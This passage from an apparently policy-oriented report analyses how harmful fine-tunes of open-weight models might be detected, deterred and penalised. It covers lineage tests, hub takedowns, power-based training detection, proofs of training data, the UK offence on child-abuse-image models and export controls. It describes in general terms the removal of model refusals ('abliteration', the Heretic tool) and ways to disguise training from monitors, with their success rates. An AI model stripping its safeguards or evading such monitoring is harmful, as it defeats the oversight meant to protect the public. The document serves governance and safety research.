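| Agreement on the next token (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from the suspect, the original and several controls | 90–95% of reported links correct, 80–90% of real links found | Models built for the same specialty can look related |
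| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | The original's answer probabilities and the suspect's answers | 87.8% of related pairs found at 1% false positives | Not tested against deliberate evasion |
| Order of training data (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The original's training order and many queries | p-value of about 10^-8 or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes | Developers rarely disclose the order |
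| Planted marks (Nasery and colleagues) | Secret prompts chosen before release | 24,576 marks in one model | Others can block a mark once it is public |

### From a match to an accusation

A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable when an investigator already suspects a particular company, but it is far too high for a search. Comparing one original with the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would produce about 18,600 false matches. An investigator with access to the models' weights can use a much stricter cut-off. At 10^-12, the same search would be expected to produce practically no false matches, and real derivatives would usually still be well below it.

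Even a certain match proves only where a model came from. A tutor fine-tuned on school lessons and a copy with its refusals removed could match the original equally well. Most derivatives are legal, since permissive licences allow anyone to make them. To show that a change is harmful, someone has to test the model's behaviour, which is difficult for the same reasons as a host's safety tests. To show which data caused the harm, they need the training file or the modifier's records.

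Lineage tests could also help screen data for subliminal learning. If a provider could obtain the weights of the model that generated the data, it could check whether that model shares an origin with the one being fine-tuned, without relying on the customer's word.

### What model hubs can see

A model hub has the uploaded files, the uploader's account details, the model's description and the number of downloads. On Hugging Face, the uploader can also declare a base model, which the site uses to list each base model's derivatives. The hub's operator cannot see the training data unless the uploader shares it, or what people do with a model after downloading it.

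Hubs are well placed to detect false or missing declarations because they hold the weights of both the new model and most of its possible parents. They could compare each upload with the most popular base models and ask the uploader to explain any undeclared match. This would expose many careless omissions and some deliberate ones. Adapters would need a different method, since an adapter file contains only the changes to a model.

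A hub often needs no test to find models whose refusals have been removed, because many are labelled as "abliterated". In 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with this label, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. They outnumbered models on the site that had lost their safeguards by other methods. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free abliteration program Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded these 13 million times, according to The Irish Times.

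These numbers are a rough guide to scale. The 13 million figure is the author's own claim and may include repeat downloads by the same person or automated system. The count of 6,000 models leaves out models without the label and may include several versions of the same altered model. Still, a tenfold rise in about two years is too large for these problems to explain. Most makers of these models are not hiding, so the hub's difficulty is deciding what to do about them.

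### Gates, reports and removals

A hub can respond to a report by asking the uploader to change the description, restricting who can download the files, or removing them. In June 2022, Hugging Face first restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's politics board. People who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

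Hubs and code-sharing sites have to distinguish harmful material from material that someone could misuse. The International AI Safety Report, which WXXI News cites, says hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. A model that never refuses does not clearly fit that description, because security researchers and the police also use such models. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, told the Financial Times that it forbids content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

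Removing an abliterated model does little to stop someone who can make another. According to WXXI News, Heretic needs only two lines of instructions and runs on a laptop costing about $400. Weidmann is also working to keep his tool available if hubs take the altered models down. The largest models cost more to edit ($4,400 for GLM-5.3), but anyone with the hardware to run one could probably afford the edit. Removal would mostly deter people who would download a ready-made model but not make their own, and some of them could be dangerous. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack.

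Removing an altered model from a hub is more useful when the model was hard to make. If somebody fine-tunes a model on hazardous biological data that took experts months to assemble, most people who download it could not reproduce the work. A hub that takes such a model down early may prevent most of the harm. It therefore makes sense for hubs to check models for added skills before checking for missing refusals, even though missing refusals are much easier to detect.

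### Civitai's ban on likeness models

Civitai, a hub for image generators, is the clearest example of a large removal. Its users had uploaded thousands of small adapters, each trained on photographs of one real person, often a female celebrity. With a suitable base model, such an adapter can produce sexual images of that person. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models that reproduce a real person's likeness. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws on deepfakes, and it lost its card payment service around the same time.

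Many of the models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them there. The adapters were small enough to copy in bulk, and Hugging Face did not stop the uploads.

Hubs could make this kind of move harder by sharing the hashes of files they have removed, as websites already do for known images of child abuse. A hub could then block an exact copy automatically. To catch altered copies, hubs would need to compare the weights of suspicious uploads with those of removed models. They would have to agree on which removals to share, because a model that breaks one site's rules may be allowed on another.

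Payment companies influenced Civitai because it needed to take payments from users. They have much less influence over free file-sharing networks or people who share adapters directly. Their rules can also be very broad. Civitai's ban covered harmless pictures of real people as well as sexual ones, so artists and satirists lost models that had hurt nobody.

### Customer checks and usage rules at computing providers

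People who lack suitable hardware can rent it. Cloud companies usually ask for a payment method, and their terms forbid illegal activity. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks have the same limits as identity checks for a fine-tuning service, and the cloud company knows even less about the work, since it typically doesn't know which model the customer will put on the machine.

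The records are most useful after someone has found a harmful model. If investigators can link the model to a rented machine, the provider may be able to tell them who paid, when the machine ran and how much computing it did. The provider can also close the account.

Providers could look for unusual amounts of computing without reading anyone's files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's processor-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. This suits rules on very large training runs, but a threshold low enough to detect fine-tuning would catch far too many people. Even the 2,200 processor-hours spent on editing GLM-5.3 equal only three processors rented for a month, and most fine-tunes take far less.

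### Recognising training from power use

Several research groups have tried to recognise training from the physical behaviour of the machines. During training, processors repeatedly run examples through the model, work out how to change its weights, and update them. Ordinary use of a model, called inference, does not update the weights. The difference can be seen in how much electricity the processors draw.

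Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe that picks up rapid changes in electric current to identify what processors were doing. They recorded 930 five-second samples from processors running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their method separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not used to develop it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, even though it was developed without examples of the disguise being tested.

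*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the same rhythm in a whole facility's power supply. In simulations where the operator didn't try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day's monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, it also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

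*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) takes a lower-overhead approach, using readings that the processors already report. Its test programs include 59 training jobs disguised as something else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had noted in April that nobody had systematically tested such methods against customers who try to evade them, and this work begins to fill that gap.

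These methods would work much better for a treaty on large training runs than for finding harmful fine-tunes. A single processor draws about a kilowatt, or one hundred-thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt facility. A probe on each processor could still recognise the job, but a three-hour fine-tune would end long before a day's monitoring was complete. Concealment would also cost too little to deter anyone. If it raised the cost by the same proportion as in the experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, a $12 fine-tune would cost between $23 and $44.

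Detecting fine-tuning would also do little to identify unapproved runs, because fine-tuning is a normal use of a rented machine. Suppose a provider's customers run 100,000 fine-tunes a month, 100 of which remove a model's refusals. A perfect training detector would flag all 100,000, and only 0.1% would be ones the provider wanted to find. It could also miss direct edits such as abliteration, which consists largely of running prompts through the model, and so looks like inference rather than training.

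### Reading customers' data, and machines at home

To tell a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one, the provider would have to inspect the model and the training data. Customers with confidential data would object, as they would to human review at a fine-tuning service. A provider that inspected every customer's models and data would also become a more attractive target for thieves. Some customers rent machines whose hardware prevents even the provider from reading the memory, and a duty to inspect data would make that protection illegal or pointless.

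*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using the same hardware protection to prove facts about a job without revealing the code or data. A customer might prove how much computing the job used, or that an approved program had checked the training file. The result would be only as reliable as the approved program, and honest customers would have to do extra work to obtain it.

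None of this affects people who use their own machines. Someone can remove the refusals from a small model on a laptop, or train an adapter for one on a gaming computer. No cloud company sees the work, and the electricity use looks like that of any other demanding program. Strict inspection of rented machines might push more people to work at home, where they leave no billing records.

### Proving which data a model learned from

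Anyone who modifies a model could also be asked to prove how they trained it, so that nobody has to search for evidence afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a checker that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

It builds on an older idea, proof of learning, in which the trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. The checker picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. If a share b of the intervals is false and the checker repeats s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is roughly

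1 − (1 − b)ˢ

If 1% are false, repeating 50 intervals gives a chance of about 40%, and repeating 300 gives one of about 95%.

The formula assumes that repeating a false interval will reveal it as false. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that researchers have found ways to fake records that pass the original check. Choi and colleagues added two safeguards. The trainer must commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, which leaves less freedom to adjust the record later. The checker also tests each saved copy for signs of the data that supposedly came just before it, since a model briefly performs unusually well on examples it has just been trained on. These checks caught all the attacks on proof of learning published at the time.

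The starting weights need checking too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a trainer could begin the record with weights already trained on private data. For a fine-tune of a public model, the checker can rule this out by comparing the hash of the starting weights with that of the published original.

Repeating the training requires someone outside the company to see both the data and the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could avoid this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for adapters. The trainer publishes a code that fixes the dataset without disclosing it, then produces a proof that the finished weights came from a named public model, by a declared training method, using only that dataset. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims only to prove a link between a model and a dataset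 that an authority has approved, such as a set of medical records.

Researchers are only beginning to define and prototype cryptographic proofs of training, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey. Some of the work it covers is still measuring which parts of training add most to the computation a proof requires. The survey also describes ZkAudit, a system that could let an auditor later ask questions about the hidden dataset and receive provably correct answers. A regulator might then be able to check whether the dataset contained a known harmful document without reading the rest.

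Some checks work without the trainer's cooperation. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their test to Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, and found strong evidence (p = 10^-60) that its developers had trained it on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states. The mistake was probably innocent, but the same test could expose a false statement about pretraining data if the order of the data is public.

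A proof of training data would be most useful to a company that wants customers to trust its model. A hospital could ask a supplier to prove that it had used only an approved set of records, and a hub could display the proof next to the model. But people who modify models anonymously would not supply a proof, and even a valid proof would not show that the dataset is safe, because harmless-looking data can misalign a model.

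## Prohibitions and penalties, and their limits

Someone who makes a harmful fine-tune can face penalties ranging from losing an account to several years in prison, if investigators can identify them. The table lists the main sanctions, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Who can incur it | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account closure | A fine-tuning service or cloud company | Its customers | Access, and any models stored there |
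| Contract damages | A court, if the developer sues | People who accepted the terms | The developer's own provable loss |
| Removal from a hub | The hub | The uploader | The public copy of the model |
| EU fine on a model provider | The European Commission | Original developers, and modifiers above the one-third compute threshold | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU fine for a prohibited practice | National authorities | Anyone who markets a banned AI system or uses one professionally | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
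| Criminal conviction | A criminal court | Individuals and companies | Up to five years in prison under the British ban on models made to produce child abuse images |

Companies can close accounts, bring contract claims and remove models from hubs without relying on any AI law, so they can act against conduct that legislators have never considered. But these penalties can do more harm to an honest firm that depends on its model than to a scammer who opens another account.

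Existing criminal law covers much of the harm that people do with altered models. Someone who writes scam emails with a fine-tuned Llama model commits fraud, just as if they had written them by hand. New offences matter mainly for people who alter or share a model but don't commit the final crime themselves.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

For both EU fines, the maximum is normally the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For prohibited practices, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

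The Commission can fine a model provider that breaks its duties intentionally or through negligence. It can also fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access to the model. But it can't impose these fines on someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model for a few dollars, because that takes far less compute than the threshold for modifiers.

The fine for prohibited practices has no compute threshold, so a two-person company could be fined for building a banned product around a ten-minute fine-tune. Hobbyists would mostly be exempt, because the Act's rules for users of AI systems don't cover purely personal activity.

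### The British ban on models made to produce child abuse images

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) contains the clearest ban on a kind of model. It criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them, as well as possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, which is wide enough to cover an adapter file or a website that runs an altered model.

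According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, ministers wanted the offence because offenders were training ordinary image generators on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. British law already banned the images but not the fine-tuned models.

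The required intent differs between making a model and possessing or supplying one. Making or adapting a model is an offence only if the model is for use in creating abuse images. For possession or supply, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the accused knew what the model was, but the accused has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A person charged with possession also has a defence if they received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

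According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. But many models can produce both lawful and illegal images, as criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson points out in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. If somebody fine-tuned a model on legal pornography and it also produced abuse images, a prosecutor might struggle to prove what the model was for.

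The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, a sentence of at least 12 months also brings the notification duties commonly known as the sex offenders register. Company directors and managers are also liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it. A hub that unknowingly stores a user's model commits no offence if it promptly removes the model or blocks access once it finds out. This condition gives a hub a stronger reason to act than a breach of a developer's licence does.

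The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for the police. In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence as not in force anywhere in the UK. Courts have used older laws to punish people who make the images. In 2024 Hugh Nelson received an 18-year sentence for offences that involved putting real children's faces on computer-generated bodies.

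The Act also contains a related offence, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, of making, adapting or supplying tools for faking intimate images. The offence could apply to some adapters of the kind Civitai removed in 2025.

### Two related measures in the EU

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how regulators will interpret it. Violators can face the larger of the two EU fines but not prison. The ban applies to AI systems that people market or use, whereas the British offence covers someone who merely keeps the altered weights on a laptop.

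EU lawmakers are preparing a criminal offence closer to the British one. Mondaq reports that the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in June 2026 to revise the directive on child sexual abuse. The new version would make it a crime to design or adapt an AI system specifically to produce abuse material, or to acquire, possess or distribute such a system, punishable by up to two years in prison. EU countries must write a directive into their own criminal law before prosecutors can rely on it.

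Legislators could ban these models by purpose because almost nobody has a lawful reason to make one. A model with its refusals removed, however, also has lawful uses. A ban on models adapted to help make biological weapons might work like the British offence, but proof would be harder, because someone designing a vaccine may train a model on much the same data.

### When a penalty deters

A simple model of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, assumes that people compare what they would gain from an offence with the penalty they can expect. If p is the chance of punishment, F the penalty and g the gain, the penalty deters when

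p × F > g

Suppose somebody can earn €500 by selling an altered model and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of punishment. To deter them, the penalty must exceed €500 ÷ 0.001, or €500,000. If the chance rose to 1 in 10, a penalty just above €5,000 would be enough. Better detection can therefore replace a very large fine, which is useful because people can't pay more than they have. For somebody with €20,000 in savings, a €500,000 fine is in practice a €20,000 fine, which deters only if the chance of punishment is above 2.5%. A prison sentence avoids this problem but places a much heavier burden on everyone involved.

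Careless modifiers don't make this calculation, because they don't know they are doing anything wrong, but they do decide whether to test a model before releasing it. Suppose a test costs €200 and catches every fault, 5% of fine-tunes are faulty, and the authorities punish one faulty release in ten. Skipping the test then carries a 0.5% chance of a penalty, so the penalty must exceed €40,000 to make testing worthwhile. If the test cost only €20, a penalty above €4,000 would be enough. Making tests cheaper is kinder than raising the penalty, and it also helps people who have never heard of the penalty.

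People who modify models anonymously can reduce their chance of being punished to almost zero. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the penalty would have to exceed €50 million to deter someone who stood to gain €500. Some of them also gain nothing that a court could measure in money. Someone who removes a model's refusals on principle, or to impress other users of a forum, may not consider the expected penalty at all.

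Living abroad lowers the chance of punishment too. The British offence applies to UK nationals and companies even when they act abroad, but a foreigner who uploads a model from elsewhere may be out of reach. Countries often refuse to hand over a suspect unless the conduct is also a crime under their own law, so the planned EU offence would help British prosecutors. Most countries have no comparable law against removing a model's refusals. The EU can fine a foreign company, but it may have trouble collecting from one with no customers or property in Europe.

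Raising penalties to make up for poor detection leads to punishments out of proportion to the offence. If investigators caught only one student in 1,000, that student would have to be fined €500,000 to offset a €500 gain. EU law requires fines under the AI Act to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, which rules out the most extreme penalties. If altering a small chatbot carried the same sentence as training a model on weapons data, someone who had already done the first would also have less reason not to do the second.

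High penalties also discourage lawful work. If one in 10,000 lawful fine-tunes wrongly drew a €500,000 penalty, the expected cost would be €50 per fine-tune, several times the roughly $12 of computing a typical small job needs. Large companies could buy insurance or pay for legal advice, but a hobbyist would probably give up.

### Free speech and licences to publish weights

A government could try to prevent harmful fine-tunes by requiring a licence before anyone publishes a powerful model's weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes American systems that could serve as templates, including the approval of aircraft designs and the staged approval of medicines. But American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before somebody speaks, so a licensing requirement would be harder to defend if weights count as speech.

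An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a language model has a claim to be "pure speech" because it is built from human expression and produces more of it. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for the law and to restrict no more speech than necessary. The essay concedes that the point is contestable and that governments could still regulate AI systems.

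Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes the opposite view. He argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It doubts that a chatbot's answers are messages from one person to another, but accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

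Rozenshtein's distinction fits most fine-tunes, since people rarely open an adapter file to learn its maker's opinions. It fits less well when the altered model is itself commentary, such as the one that sang in Xi Jinping's voice. Doubts about whether weights can be copyrighted don't settle whether publishing them is protected, because American law protects the publication of facts even though nobody can copyright them.

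*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme while the First Amendment question remains open. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, requiring the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. An agency that licenses weights could follow the same rules, although testing a model's dangers fairly may take longer than reviewing a film.

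A law that punishes a harmful act is easier to defend than a licence, but courts can still strike it down. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down parts of a ban on computer-made child abuse images, reasoning that making them had not harmed a real child. Congress passed a narrower law the following year. A US version of the British offence would have to take account of that ruling, at least for models that generate images only of invented children.

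### Export controls and published copies

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, two of its hosted models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

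The order is good evidence of how much control a government can have over a hosted model. A single letter to one company stopped all outside use, including by Americans whom the order did not concern. The order's legal basis is less clear. A customer who queries a hosted model never receives the weights, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported.

Such a letter would not work for a model whose weights are already public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers cannot recall such a model. Gpt-oss-120b was downloaded about 3 million times in one month, and if 99.9% of those copies were deleted, about 3,000 would remain. American export rules also generally don't cover published material, and they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

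Export controls could still delay the first publication of an American model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that they would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and would do little about misuse within the United States. Khawam thinks export controls can work if governments apply them at the right points. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because a country can count and inspect them, but controlling them would slow the training of new models far more than the cheap fine-tuning of existing ones.

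### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. They were reacting to Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories that day, not including OpenAI or Google, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Both signed later, as the list grew to more than 200 names, including Hugging Face and GitHub, but Anthropic did not sign.

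The letter admits that modified versions of open-weight models are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that a ban would still make people less safe. Attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders of hospitals and power grids need models of similar strength that they can adapt and run themselves. Closed models can also fail or be broken into without outsiders noticing, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. With open weights, thousands of researchers can look for faults and build safeguards. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

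Much of the research on fine-tuning supports the argument about outside scrutiny, because researchers developed lineage tests, training defences and data filters largely on models they could download. The letter's point about control is also sound. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can keep using it for as long as it likes, whereas OpenAI's customers will lose their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

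In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not hinder criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

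Amodei disagrees with the letter about who benefits from wide access. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. If the attacker has that advantage, giving both sides the same model makes things worse. Nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released, so he wants developers to find out before release whether a model would give attackers this advantage.

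Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, who fear that safety rules would protect the largest companies from competition. The Next Web notes that the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's model, which gives Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. The signatories include companies that earn more when open-weight models spread, because they sell chips, rent out computers or host models. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour big AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

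The letter is most convincing on hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can send the repair to every user within days. Biology has no such quick repair, and Amodei is more convincing there. His proposal would test each model separately, so nobody would have to decide in advance which side is right in general. Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban a terrible idea but saying that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. For open weights, the test would also have to cover fine-tuned versions, since somebody will make them.

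A penalty for developers who skip such a test would deter better than a penalty for people who modify models. A developer that publishes under its own name is easy to find, so punishment is almost certain and the fine only has to exceed the gain. But the gain could be large. If a company made €100 million by releasing a model untested, a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed that only if its turnover were above about €3.3 billion. The rule also would not apply to developers in countries that haven't adopted it. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

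### Exemptions for safety research

Bans on altered models can make it a crime to test them. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), a speaker warned that people checking whether a model can produce abuse images risk prosecution if it does. Without such checks, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail, as the minister responsible wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025).

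Britain's answer is to let the government create a testing defence through regulations. Ministers would authorise particular people or organisations and set strict conditions for their work. Hanson extended the plan beyond child abuse images to extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. Separately, the Act protects Ofcom (the communications regulator), the intelligence agencies, and anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

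An independent researcher who downloads a suspicious model to examine it might qualify for the crime-prevention defence, but would have to prove it in court after being charged. Authorisation gives more certainty, though ministers may prefer to authorise large companies and well-known charities. That narrow approach is reasonable for child abuse images, because the test itself can produce illegal material.

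Research on refusals, backdoors and emergent misalignment needs a broader exemption, because much of it comes from small university teams that change their plans from week to week. But a malicious modifier could claim to be a researcher. A short notice to a regulator before the work starts would help to tell the two apart, since a dated notice would be hard to fake afterwards. Researchers could also agree to store the altered weights securely and to warn the developer about serious faults. In return, they would be free to publish their findings, though not necessarily the weights or any harmful dataset.

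Researchers protected from prosecution could still face private sanctions. A provider could close a researcher's account, and a developer could sue for breach of a licence that forbids removing safeguards. Legislators could make such terms unenforceable against registered safety research and require the largest hosted services to give those researchers access.
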